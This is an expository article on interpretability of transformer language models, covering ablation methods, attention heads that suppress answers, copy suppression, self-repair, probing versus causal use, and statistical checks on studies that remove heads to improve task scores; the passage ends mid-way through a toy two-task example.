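# Capabilities that the rest of a neural network suppresses

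## Ablation, circuits and what it means to suppress a capability

Removing part of a trained neural network can make the network better at a task. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) got this result in language models by switching off at most three small components per task, without further training.

Deleting part of a network sometimes raises its score on a task because that part was suppressing an ability the network already had. The score can also rise for more mundane reasons, and telling these cases apart takes some care. The same problem comes up when a chatbot refuses a request it could have answered, or when developers train a model to lose knowledge that later resurfaces. Understanding all of these cases requires knowing what the parts of a network do and exactly what happens when someone removes one.

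### How a transformer completes a sentence

Most language models are transformers, which take in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) works through the prompt "Michael Jordan plays", treating each word as one token.

Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every later component of the model takes the current vector at some position, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. This running total is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that it is just the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. A component's output stays in the sum unless another component adds its negative.

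Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do the adding. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. MLP layers work on one position at a time and hold much of what the model has memorized. In Beckmann's idealized account, a head first copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP layer there combines the two into a pattern for the athlete, which triggers associations stored in the layer's weights, such as playing basketball. Another head then copies "basketball" to the position of "plays", where the model predicts what comes next.

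Measurements on real models show a similar but less tidy pattern. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-2 builds up information about the subject in its early and middle layers, then moves the requested attribute to the last position, mainly through attention. For prompts about which sport someone plays, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found some attention heads that draw facts from the athlete's name and others that use the words about sport to raise the scores of many sports at once, whoever the athlete is. Some heads do both, and no single head has to determine the answer.

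At the end, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The resulting scores are logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the logit of a token *t* is

logit(*t*) = *u*ₜ · (*x*₀ + *o*₁ + *o*₂ + … + *o*ₙ),

where *u*ₜ is the stored vector for the token, *x*₀ the starting vector at the last position, and each *o* the output of one component there. The dot product spreads over the sum, so every component makes its own direct contribution to the logit of "basketball", and that contribution can be negative. Suppose three components contribute +3, +2 and −4, everything else cancels out, and "tennis" has a logit of 2. "Basketball" loses, 1 to 2. Delete the component that contributes −4 and, if nothing else moves, it wins 5 to 2. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of components like this, heads and neurons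 that take in information and add back its negative, and suggested that they might be clearing space in the stream.

Interpretability researchers also work with units smaller than heads and layers. A feature is a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while running) that represents an identifiable concept. Beckmann compares it to a slider that components push up or down. A popular way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) caution that the dictionary is not unique, so a feature found this way is one of several possible descriptions.

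Steering means adding such a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. A common method takes the average activation over examples of truthful answers, subtracts the average over false ones, multiplies the difference by a chosen strength, and adds the result as the model generates each token. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes this method in detail.

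### Taking a component out

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Later layers still take a vector from that component as input, so removing the contribution always means replacing it with some other value, and the choice of value affects the result more than one might expect.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) helps explain why by splitting a head's output on an input *x* into an average part *μ* and a part *δ*(*x*) that varies with the input, so that *o*(*x*) = *μ* + *δ*(*x*). Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces the output with *μ*, which removes only *δ*(*x*). Resampling ablation uses the output from another input *x*′, which keeps *μ* but replaces *δ*(*x*) with *δ*(*x*′).

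When the average activation *μ* is close to zero, zero ablation and mean ablation should have similar effects, and they do. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy drops from the two methods across grammar tests. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five model families with average activations near zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero.

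Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe a case where two ablation methods give opposite results. They used a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x, with weights compiled from a short program rather than trained. One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling it therefore changes nothing, but zeroing it destroys information the model needs, so whether the connection matters depends on which ablation is used.

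A circuit is a subnetwork that researchers propose to explain how a model does one task. A subnetwork is a trained network with some parts switched off and the rest unchanged, and its mask is the list of which parts are on and off. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the whole model's score when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Miller and colleagues re-scored a well-known GPT-2 circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence about two people. The original faithfulness score was 87%, but reasonable changes to the method shifted it considerably, in some variants to above 100%.

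An ablation deletes information, but the replacement value can also give later layers false information, by making one input look like another or by producing a combination of values that never arose in training. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. To estimate the size of the spoofing effect, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm. On the two-names task, for the median component, that constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage measured with the standard methods came from the inserted value.

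Li and Janson were concerned with misleading replacement values that lower a model's performance, but such values can also raise it. If a model answers "no" too often on a yes-or-no test, any replacement that tilts it towards "yes" will raise the score. So if the score rises under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, the likely explanation is that the component pushes the output the same way on every input, or that the zeros had a side effect. The gain is poor evidence that the component was blocking particular answers.

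Later components can also partly make up for the loss after an ablation, and Hu and colleagues note that the amount of this self-repair varies from input to input. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out that if two heads are redundant, removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large effect, so a head's importance depends on which others are present.

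### Four reasons why a model fails

Suppose a model completes "Michael Jordan plays" with "tennis". At least four things could be wrong.

The capability may be absent because training never linked this athlete to basketball. It may also be present but inactive. Beckmann observes that an association in the weights is a standing disposition that has an effect only when the right trigger arises, and perhaps this prompt does not produce the trigger. Components that serve another task may interfere, such as a head that usefully repeats words from earlier in the text but here copies a stray "tennis". Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which heads in multilingual models interfered with a particular language. Or something may block the answer specifically, lowering "basketball" because the model is about to output it.

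These predict different observations. The table refers to probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read a variable off a model's activations.

| Explanation | Can a probe read the answer when the model fails? | What brings the answer out | Effect on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No | Further training, or an intervention that itself supplies the answer | Depends on the training |
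| Present but not called on | Usually not, until the trigger appears | A different prompt, or adding the trigger feature; deletions do little | Small |
| Interference | Often, though the harm may come before there is an answer to read | Removing the interfering component | The task that the component serves gets worse |
| Specific block | Yes, upstream of the block | Removing the blocking component or signal; adding the signal elsewhere causes the same failure | Small, unless they rely on the same block |

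A component or signal suppresses a capability when it keeps an available computation or answer from reaching the output. Blocking that computation or answer specifically always counts as suppression. Interference from a component that serves another task counts only if the model had the answer, or a working way to compute it, and the interference drowned that out.

Absence is the hardest of the four to establish, because the evidence for it is that interventions had no effect, and an intervention can also have no effect because it is broken. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) planned to steer a model's intermediate states and see whether the answer followed. It first tested steering at the point where the model gives its answer, where steering ought to work if it works anywhere. Steering there changed none of 400 answers, so the paper called the experiment uninterpretable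 and drew no conclusion in either direction. I think any claim that a model lacks an ability should meet the same standard.

Distinguishing between interference and a specific block is also difficult in practice, because it requires finding the other task that the component serves, which a handful of benchmarks may well miss.

### Three tests

A claim of suppression needs support from three tests. The readout test checks whether the answer can be decoded inside the model, the release test checks whether a targeted intervention releases it, and the control test checks whether matched random interventions fail to release it.

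*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) applies a careful version of the readout test to models that answer yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. It counts an answer as encoded only if a linear readout recovers it, the same readout flips when a minimal change to the question reverses the correct answer, and sham and random directions stay at chance.

A probe may find an answer in a model's representations that the model cannot use. A powerful enough probe could compute the answer from a representation of the question alone, since the question usually determines the answer. The answer may also be encoded where no later component uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count shapes. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the representations of patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those representations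 with ones from another image no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse but the replacement did change the answer, so a weak probe result does not rule out a causal role.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran a cleaner version with small models that learn to close nested brackets. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, but removing the directions the probes relied on left accuracy unchanged on the harder variants of the task. Masking the single attention link from the closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by 0.967, while masking a random link cut it by 0.014. The models had only two layers of one head each, and further experiments suggested that attention makes some use of the depth information. But *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026)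 reports a similar result for a model that solves Sudoku and mazes, where removing the probe directions had effects comparable to random controls.

The gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses can persist up to the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a model that always outputs class zero, although the logit of the other class determines the right answer exactly. A probe on the logits would always find the right answer, but the model's output would not depend on it.

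The release test removes a component, or subtracts a direction, and checks whether the network then gives the correct answer on new inputs. If it does, the rest of the network was able to produce that answer. However, the intervention could supply the ability itself if it contains enough information. Choosing three heads out of a thousand means picking one of about 166 million combinations, which takes roughly 27 bits of information. That is far too little to specify how to do arithmetic but plenty to fit the quirks of a small test set, so the gain has to hold up on data not used in the search. An optimized steering vector has hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers, so it deserves more suspicion.

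In Wang and Veitch's experiments, the success of an edit at a location gave almost no information about that location. They started with 16 of the model's 1,024 heads, which probes had picked out as carrying truthfulness. Steering these heads with the averaging recipe worked far better than steering random ones. When they optimized the edits, editing the chosen heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning all of it, but optimized edits at random heads were often just as good. Of 24 heads drawn at random and edited one at a time, five matched the full fine-tune.

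The right matched control depends on the intervention. For ablations, the random set should at least have the same size and mix of component types. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, also matched by layer. Huang removed five selected GPT-2 heads one at a time and tested the model on held-out examples of a copying task. Each removal lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of five heads, of either kind, had an average effect as large as the selected heads'. It is less clear that the heads were specific to copying, because their extra effect relative to an arithmetic task was not clearly above chance (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

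Huang's audit also found a coding mistake that is easy to make when switching off a single head. A natural way to code this zeroes part of the layer's output after the heads have been mixed together, which removes part of every head's contribution. The faulty and corrected versions produced nearly unrelated rankings of the heads (a correlation of 0.057), with no overlap in the top five.

Even if ablating a component does more harm than ablating random ones, the component may not be specific to one task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in several models. For most tasks, ablating these circuits did more harm than ablating random sets of components of the same size and type. But with one of their two extraction methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing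 another task's circuit did. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. A suppression claim therefore needs a comparison with other tasks as well as with other components. If the intervention was found by a search, the random alternatives also need the same amount of searching, because Wang and Veitch's chosen heads no longer looked special once the random heads got equal treatment.

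## Attention heads that write against the answer

The best-known components that lower the right answer's logit were found in a task the model almost always gets right. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

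Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 do most of the final copying (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero). They attend mainly to "Mary" and raise the logit of whatever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues call them name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. The team found these heads by replacing each head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and letting the change reach the logits without passing through other heads. This shrank the lead of "Mary" when the replaced output came from a name mover, and increased it when the output came from 10.7 or 11.10. Heads that mainly lower the logits of particular tokens, like these two, are called negative heads.

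In the original experiments, head 9.9 is a name mover that raises the right name's score, although Kadem and Zheng describe it as a suppressor in this circuit and credit the original study with a 12-point accuracy gain from ablating it. A gain that large is impossible on the standard sentences, where the model is already right 99.3% of the time. The real negative heads reduce the right name's lead but rarely push it out of first place, so on this task they do not suppress a capability in the sense of the previous section.

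### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. They found that its main job has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text.
2. The head picks up that prediction at the current position and attends back to the earlier occurrence of the token.
3. The head lowers that token's logit.

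For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are only three possible next words and the head subtracts 2 from the logit of "love".

| Word | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
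|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 5 | 67% | 3 | 21% |
| war | 4 | 24% | 4 | 58% |
| peace | 3 | 9% | 3 | 21% |

Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next word. The head cuts the loss from 1.41 to 0.55 if that word is "war", but raises it from 0.41 to 1.55 if the word is "love". With these numbers, the head lowers the average loss as long as "love" is right in fewer than about 43% of such cases. The earlier layers give "love" a probability of 67%, so the head helps only if they are badly overconfident.

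This also explains head 10.7's behavior in the names task. The name movers confidently copy "Mary", and 10.7 suppresses that copy as it would any other confident one. The copied name is always the right answer in these sentences, so a head that suppresses copying appears to work against the model.

Part of the evidence comes from the weights alone. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, that token was among the ten whose predicted scores the head would lower most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was that same token.

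To measure how much of the head's behavior this accounts for, they removed everything the head does except the last two steps, and compared the damage with that from mean-ablating its direct effect on the output. With *D* as the average distance (the KL divergence) between the altered and the original predictions, the share explained is

1 − *D*(only copy suppression kept) / *D*(head's direct effect ablated) = 76.9%.

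Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% when increases and decreases in the loss are not allowed to cancel out. Recomputing the head's attention using only the part of its input that directly encodes the predicted token recovered just 25% of its effect. Something else in the input also controls where the head attends, but the researchers could not identify it.

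A model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Most heads in GPT-2 small make the model more confident, but head 10.7 makes it less confident. The appendix reports that this head reduces overconfidence, but also that removing its direct effect changes the model from net overconfident to net underconfident. These two statements conflict, so the finding that the head spreads probability over more tokens is safer to rely on.

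### Self-repair

The names task also gave an early sign that ablation can mislead, because other heads may compensate for the ones removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the right name's lead fell by only 5%. Other heads began copying "Mary" in their place, and head 10.7 switched from lowering the right name's lead to raising it. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads, which have much less to suppress once nothing upstream is confidently copying "Mary".

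In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair on ordinary text in several model families. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

Some of this comes from components that cancel each other. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one reads that output and subtracts 0.7. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The first component's direct contribution is therefore 1, while its ablation effect, which includes the later component's response, is 0.3.

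Another part comes from the rescaling step that the previous section left out of the logit formula. Before computing logits, the model divides the final vector by a number *S* that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number *S*′ and everything that remains gets larger. If the ablation affects nothing else, the change in the logit is

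Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S*′) · Δdirect,

where Δdirect is the change in the head's own contribution. Take a right answer with a logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.2 to it, and a ratio *S*/*S*′ of 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second about −0.20, so removing a helpful head raises the right answer's logit by about 0.1. Rushing and Nanda observed such rises in a last-layer head of Pythia-160M (Pythia is a family of open research models) under zero ablation. Across models, they estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, and they treat that number as a rough guide.

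A rise in the correct answer's logit after zero ablation can make a helpful head look like a negative one. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the LayerNorm divisor fixed. Neither removes the problem entirely, because the model's self-repair sometimes exceeds the head's original contribution.

Researchers still don't know why models repair themselves. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same self-repair in models trained without dropout. They also found that late MLP layers lower the probability of whichever token is currently most likely, so attention heads are not the only components that suppress the leading answer.

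### Writers and cancellers

In GPT-2 small, the negative heads rarely change which name the model ranks first. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studies heads that respond to worked examples in a prompt, and describes some whose removal does change answers. Earlier research had combined the outputs of such heads into a "function vector", which can make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, without any examples.

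Wang's prompts show four pairs of numbers, each labeled A or B according to a hidden rule, and ask for the label of a fifth pair. One family of rules mostly compares the numbers or their sum with a threshold, and the other tests whether the sum is divisible by some number. Wang used heads' direct effect on the answer when the rule changed to sort them into writers, which supported the right label, and cancellers, which opposed it, in three Pythia models. Wang then kept the groups fixed and removed each one on 500 new prompts per setting.

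Zero-ablating the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule family, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The largest gain was in Pythia-410M, which rose from 54.6% to 61.4%, or 34 more right answers. In the same setting, removing the writers lowered the log-odds of the right label by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised them by 0.29. Removing both left the log-odds almost unchanged, so an experiment that only ablated the two groups together would have hidden their effects.

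The log-odds results are stronger evidence than the accuracy gains. They kept the same direction under mean ablation and in repeated splits of the data, whereas the accuracy change under mean ablation ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points. On the divisibility task, mean-ablating the writers also raised accuracy, by 4.0 to 8.8 points, more than mean-ablating the cancellers did. A general lean towards one label could explain this. If the number pairs were drawn evenly, always giving the more common label would score about 71% on the divisibility task and 61% on the other, while the unmodified models scored 54.6% to 60.8%. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore come from a change in the models' default guess rather than better use of the rule.

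A head's role can also change with the task. Head 11.4 of Pythia-410M makes the most negative direct contribution of any canceller on both rule tasks. But it helps slightly when the model has to produce antonyms, where removing it lowers the right answer's logit by 0.069, and it has almost no effect on country capitals. Removing the threshold task's whole group of cancellers lowers the right antonym's logit by 1.56 but raises the right capital's. This looks more like interference than a block on one specific answer.

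### When the instruction is to withhold a word

Sometimes a model suppresses the right answer because the user told it to. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2-chat, a chatbot model from Meta, to complete factual statements truthfully but never to say a certain word. Forbidding the right answer cut its odds more than 1,000-fold compared with forbidding a wrong one. The study kept only facts that the model answered correctly when the forbidden word was a different one, so the model had the knowledge.

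The smallest version of the model has 1,057 components that write to the final position: the starting vector, 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers. The researchers took component outputs from runs where the right answer was forbidden and inserted them into runs where it was allowed. Inserting 35 of them (28 heads and 7 MLP layers) was enough to reproduce the full drop. The two larger versions needed 36 and 34, although they have many more components.

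Many of these heads resemble the negative heads in GPT-2. The ten most important gave the forbidden word an average of 19.6% of their attention, compared with 0.86% for the remaining heads, and they tended to lower the logit of whatever they attended to. The most important, head 18.9, gave the forbidden word 57.1% of its attention, but another in the top dozen gave it only 0.04%. The researchers could not fully work out what determines where any of the heads attends.

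The model's replacement answers suggest that the rest of the computation is unchanged. If the model would normally rank "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis" in that order, forbidding "Football" reliably produces "Tennis". The suppressor heads suppress the right answer and its close variants, so the model gives the next candidate.

The heads can also suppress a correct answer by mistake. In one example, the forbidden word was irrelevant and the model gave the right answer, "California", a probability of 96.3%. Adding a harmless mention of California elsewhere in the instructions reduced this to 17.7%, and the model answered "San Francisco". Restoring the top suppressor head's output from the run without that mention brought "California" back to 37.3% and first place. Restoring three heads and four MLP layers brought it to 94.3%. This comes close to the release test described earlier,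 but it covers only one prompt, and the restored outputs came from a run that already favored the right answer.

Newer work on negation finds similar heads, but they account for a smaller share of the effect. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) selected five heads in Google's Gemma 3 that help suppress the original answer when a question is negated. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from the non-negated question shifted the balance between the original and negated answers by 21.4% on a normalized scale, compared with 2.1% for random heads from the same layers. The contrast was weaker in a smaller Gemma model, at 29.5% versus 12.0%. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) concludes that attention mostly promotes the negated answer and, to a lesser extent, suppresses the original one.

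*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that telling a model not to mention a concept slightly reduced average attention to it but increased the attention from some middle-layer heads. This would be expected if a head has to attend to a word to make the model less likely to output it. Later sections consider whether refusing a harmful request works in a similar way.

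### Defects, calibration or tools

GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, has a negative head whose usefulness depends on where it attends. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that on the names task, head 19.1 attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of that name, which is the wrong answer. No other head contributed more to the right name's lead over the wrong one. On a second task, which lists three colored objects and asks for the color of one, the same head attends mostly to the first token and has little effect. The model answers 49.6% of these questions correctly.

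Merullo and colleagues then forced head 19.1 to attend to the two wrong colors, and accuracy rose to 78.1%. Also redirecting three heads that steer the copying heads away from wrong options raised it to 93.7%. The experimenters had to know the right answer to decide where to point the heads, so these results are weak evidence of a hidden ability, but they are good evidence that 19.1 lowers the score of whatever it attends to, on either task.

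Training histories also count against the idea that these heads are simply defects. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed three Pythia models as they learned the names task. Early in training, the models tended to predict the repeated name, which is wrong. Pythia-160M's accuracy was 31.7% at its lowest, while its general language prediction was still improving. At that point, heads that copy the repeated name were already active, but the head that later lowers that name's score gave the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention. A thousand training steps later, as the model recovered, that share was 85%.

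Dahiya and Blondin then copied the finished head's weights into the early model and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose to 68.7%, and the gap in average lead between the early and finished models shrank by 35%. In the two larger models, the gap shrank by 68% and 41%. Here a suppressing head corrects an error that other heads make.

The order of events fits one theory from McDougall and colleagues, that negative heads form to restrain crude copying learned earlier. Another of their theories is that the heads form to reduce overconfidence. The two are hard to separate, since crude copying is a source of overconfidence, and Dahiya and Blondin did not establish why copying comes first.

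The evidence suggests that most of these heads are useful in some contexts. Reducing confidence describes what head 10.7 does in GPT-2 small well, but it does not describe a head that carries out an instruction or one that lowers the score of a wrong name. The Pythia cancellers are the most likely to be defects, at least on the rule tasks, although some of them help with antonyms.

Harm on a particular set of examples is a poor way to identify a defective head. McDougall and colleagues found that, on web text, head 10.7 worsens the prediction almost as often as it improves it. Most other heads in the last three layers also directly harm more than a quarter of predictions, and two late heads harm the majority, while still helping on average. Someone who chose the right examples could therefore build a test on which removing almost any of these heads raised the score.

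## Removing a few attention heads to improve a task

To test fairly whether removing attention heads helps a model, researchers have to choose the heads using one set of questions and score the model on another. Nguyen and colleagues did this in October 2026 for three small language models and four tasks. They looked for a small set of heads whose removal makes a model better at a given task without further training, a problem they call capability enhancement localization. They found such a set for all twelve combinations of model and task.

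### The search

The models are SmolLM3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, in versions with about three billion parameters and 576 or 672 attention heads. The tasks are arithmetic problems, yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage (HellaSwag) and writing short Python programs (MBPP). For each model and task, the search has two stages:

1. Set the output of one head to zero, score the model on a discovery set, and repeat for every head. Keep the ten heads whose removal helped most.
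2. Try all 165 pairs and triples from those ten, and pick the best set of one, two or three heads.

If two sets of heads give the same gain, the search picks the one that causes fewer errors on questions the intact model answered correctly. The team then fixed the chosen set and tested it on questions not used in the search. Each discovery set had 2,000 examples, except MBPP's, which had 374.

Screening heads one at a time takes less compute than testing them together, but it can miss combinations, such as two redundant heads that do the same damage. A helpful set may therefore exist even if the search finds none.

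### Which gains are larger than chance

The gains range from 13.1 percentage points down to 1.3. Whether a small gain means anything depends on how many answers changed. Suppose a removal fixes *f* answers and breaks *g*. The net gain is *f* − *g*, and if fixes and breaks were equally likely, its standard error would be √(*f* + *g*). The gain is more than two standard errors above zero only if

*f* + *g* < (*f* − *g*)² / 4.

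SmolLM3's gain of 1.6 points on MBPP is eight problems out of 500. The gain passes this check only if removing the heads changed fewer than 16 results in total. If the removal fixed 20 programs and broke 12, a gain at least this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The last column of the table gives the limit on changed results for every gain, as a share of the test set.

| Model | Task | Intact | Heads removed | Extra right answers | Gain passes if fewer than this share of results changed |
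|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Arithmetic | 70.4% | 83.5% | 131 of 1,000 | Always passes |
| SmolLM3 | BoolQ | 82.6% | 84.9% | 77 of 3,270 | 45% |
| SmolLM3 | HellaSwag | 75.8% | 77.1% | 130 of 10,042 | 42% |
| SmolLM3 | MBPP | 50.4% | 52.0% | 8 of 500 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 | Arithmetic | 89.5% | 90.9% | 14 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 | BoolQ | 80.2% | 82.4% | 70 of 3,270 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 | HellaSwag | 75.0% | 76.7% | 164 of 10,042 | 67% |
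| Qwen2.5 | MBPP | 60.4% | 62.2% | 9 of 500 | 4% |
| Llama-3.2 | Arithmetic | 68.0% | 74.3% | 63 of 1,000 | 99% |
| Llama-3.2 | BoolQ | 78.7% | 81.3% | 83 of 3,270 | 53% |
| Llama-3.2 | HellaSwag | 71.6% | 73.8% | 215 of 10,042 | Always passes |
| Llama-3.2 | MBPP | 47.8% | 53.0% | 26 of 500 | 34% |

The gains for SmolLM3 and Qwen2.5 on MBPP, and for Qwen2.5 on arithmetic, may be due to chance. The two MBPP gains are especially doubtful because even a small change to a model can alter a generated program in many places. Chance could explain the other nine gains only if the removal changed at least a third of the results, which is unlikely when accuracy moves by so little. Chance is also unlikely to explain all twelve gains together. If no removal had any real effect, all twelve changes in accuracy would be positive about once in 4,000 tries, or somewhat more often because the three models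 answered the same questions.

The strongest result is SmolLM3's improvement on arithmetic. Choosing which three heads to remove adds too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so the rest of the network must already have been able to produce the extra right answers. This satisfies the release test from the first section. It is less clear what the heads were doing, because the problems used to choose them came from the same pool as the test problems, and accuracy could have risen either because the model calculated better or because it more often gave its answer in the form the scorer expects.

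The experiments also lack several controls. They only zero heads, so the gains on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions may come from removing a constant bias towards "yes" or "no". Mean ablation would help to check this. They don't compare the chosen heads with random heads that were searched equally thoroughly. They also don't check whether removing the heads harmed other tasks, which is the main way to recognize interference.

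Two members of the team had made that last check in earlier work on the opposite problem, finding heads that a task needs. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed many random sets of heads, measured accuracy each time, and fitted a regression to estimate each head's separate effect. Zeroing as few as five of the heads they identified cut performance on the target task by up to 60% but left performance on unrelated benchmarks largely intact. The regression also gives positive coefficients to heads whose removal seems to help, so it could be another way to look for harmful heads.

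### The best of many noisy scores

Searches like these are prone to the winner's curse, in which the best of many noisy measurements tends to look better than it is. Suppose that no head has any real effect on MBPP, but that removing any one of them changes the results on 30 of the 374 discovery problems, with each change equally likely to fix a program or break one. The best of 576 heads would then appear to solve about 17 more programs, a gain of 4.5 points that would disappear on new problems. The small MBPP discovery set may be one reason two of the three MBPP test gains are so small.

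In earlier work on mathematical reasoning, *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) removed heads one at a time from four layers of several models and scored each version on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. In their most striking example, removing one head from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized for mathematics, raised its accuracy on counting and probability by 16 points. They chose that head by its score on the same questions and did not test it on separate ones.

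MATH500 has 38 questions in that category, so a 16-point gain is six questions. The model has 12 heads per layer, which makes 48 candidates. If removing any head changed eight of the 38 answers at random, with each change equally likely to correct an answer or make it wrong, the best of the 48 removals would still gain about six questions on average. The search also covered six other subjects and three other models, and this example was the most favorable one highlighted in the paper.

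The scores for individual heads also suggest noise, since every removal is compared with the same run of the intact model. The paper's appendix lists these scores for layer 21. In geometry, 11 of the 12 removals beat the intact model and the other tied with it. In precalculus, 9 of the 12 did worse, two did better and one tied. The intact model probably happened to do badly on the 41 geometry questions and well on the 56 precalculus questions, so most disturbances moved its score towards a more typical level. That is more likely than nearly every head in the layer harming geometry while most of the same heads help precalculus.

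Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen then built a more reliable method. It learns from 1,500 training problems which head to remove for each kind of question, and they tested it on separate problems. For each new question, it removes the *N* most promising heads, one at a time, and produces *N* answers. It succeeds if at least one of them is right. For nearly all values of *N*, the method beat both ordinary random sampling and a random choice among heads whose removal had helped in training. With several answers, though, some of the benefit comes from variety. Different removals produce different mistakes, so one of the answers can be right even if no head was holding the model back.

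### How training can leave a harmful head in place

If removing a head makes a model better at a task, one might expect training to have removed its influence already. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this need not happen, even when training works perfectly. They study a tiny attention model that learns two tasks at once. Each input is a list of three numbers, built from *U*, *V* and *W*, which are each +1 or −1 at random. In one version of their setup, the tasks are:

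| | Input | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | (*U*, *V*, 0) | *V* |
| Task B | (*U*, 0, *W*) | 2*U* + *W* |

The tasks disagree about *U*. A model doing task A should ignore it, and a model doing task B should double it.

The attention model turns out to multiply each of the three inputs by a coefficient and add up the results. With coefficients *w*₀, *w*₁ and *w*₂, the average squared errors are

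error on A = *w*₀² + (*w*₁ − 1)²

error on B = (*w*₀ − 2)² + (*w*₂ − 1)².

Training weights the tasks equally. Setting *w*₁ and *w*₂ to 1 suits both tasks, but the best *w*₀ is 0 for A and 2 for B. The sum *w*₀² + (*w*₀ − 2)² is smallest at *w*₀ = 1, so training sets *w*₀ to 1, which leaves an error of 1 on each task. For example, if *U* is 1 and *V* is −1, the right answer on task A is −1, but the model gives 1 − 1 = 0. On task B, if *U* and *W* are both 1, the right answer is 3, but the model gives 2.

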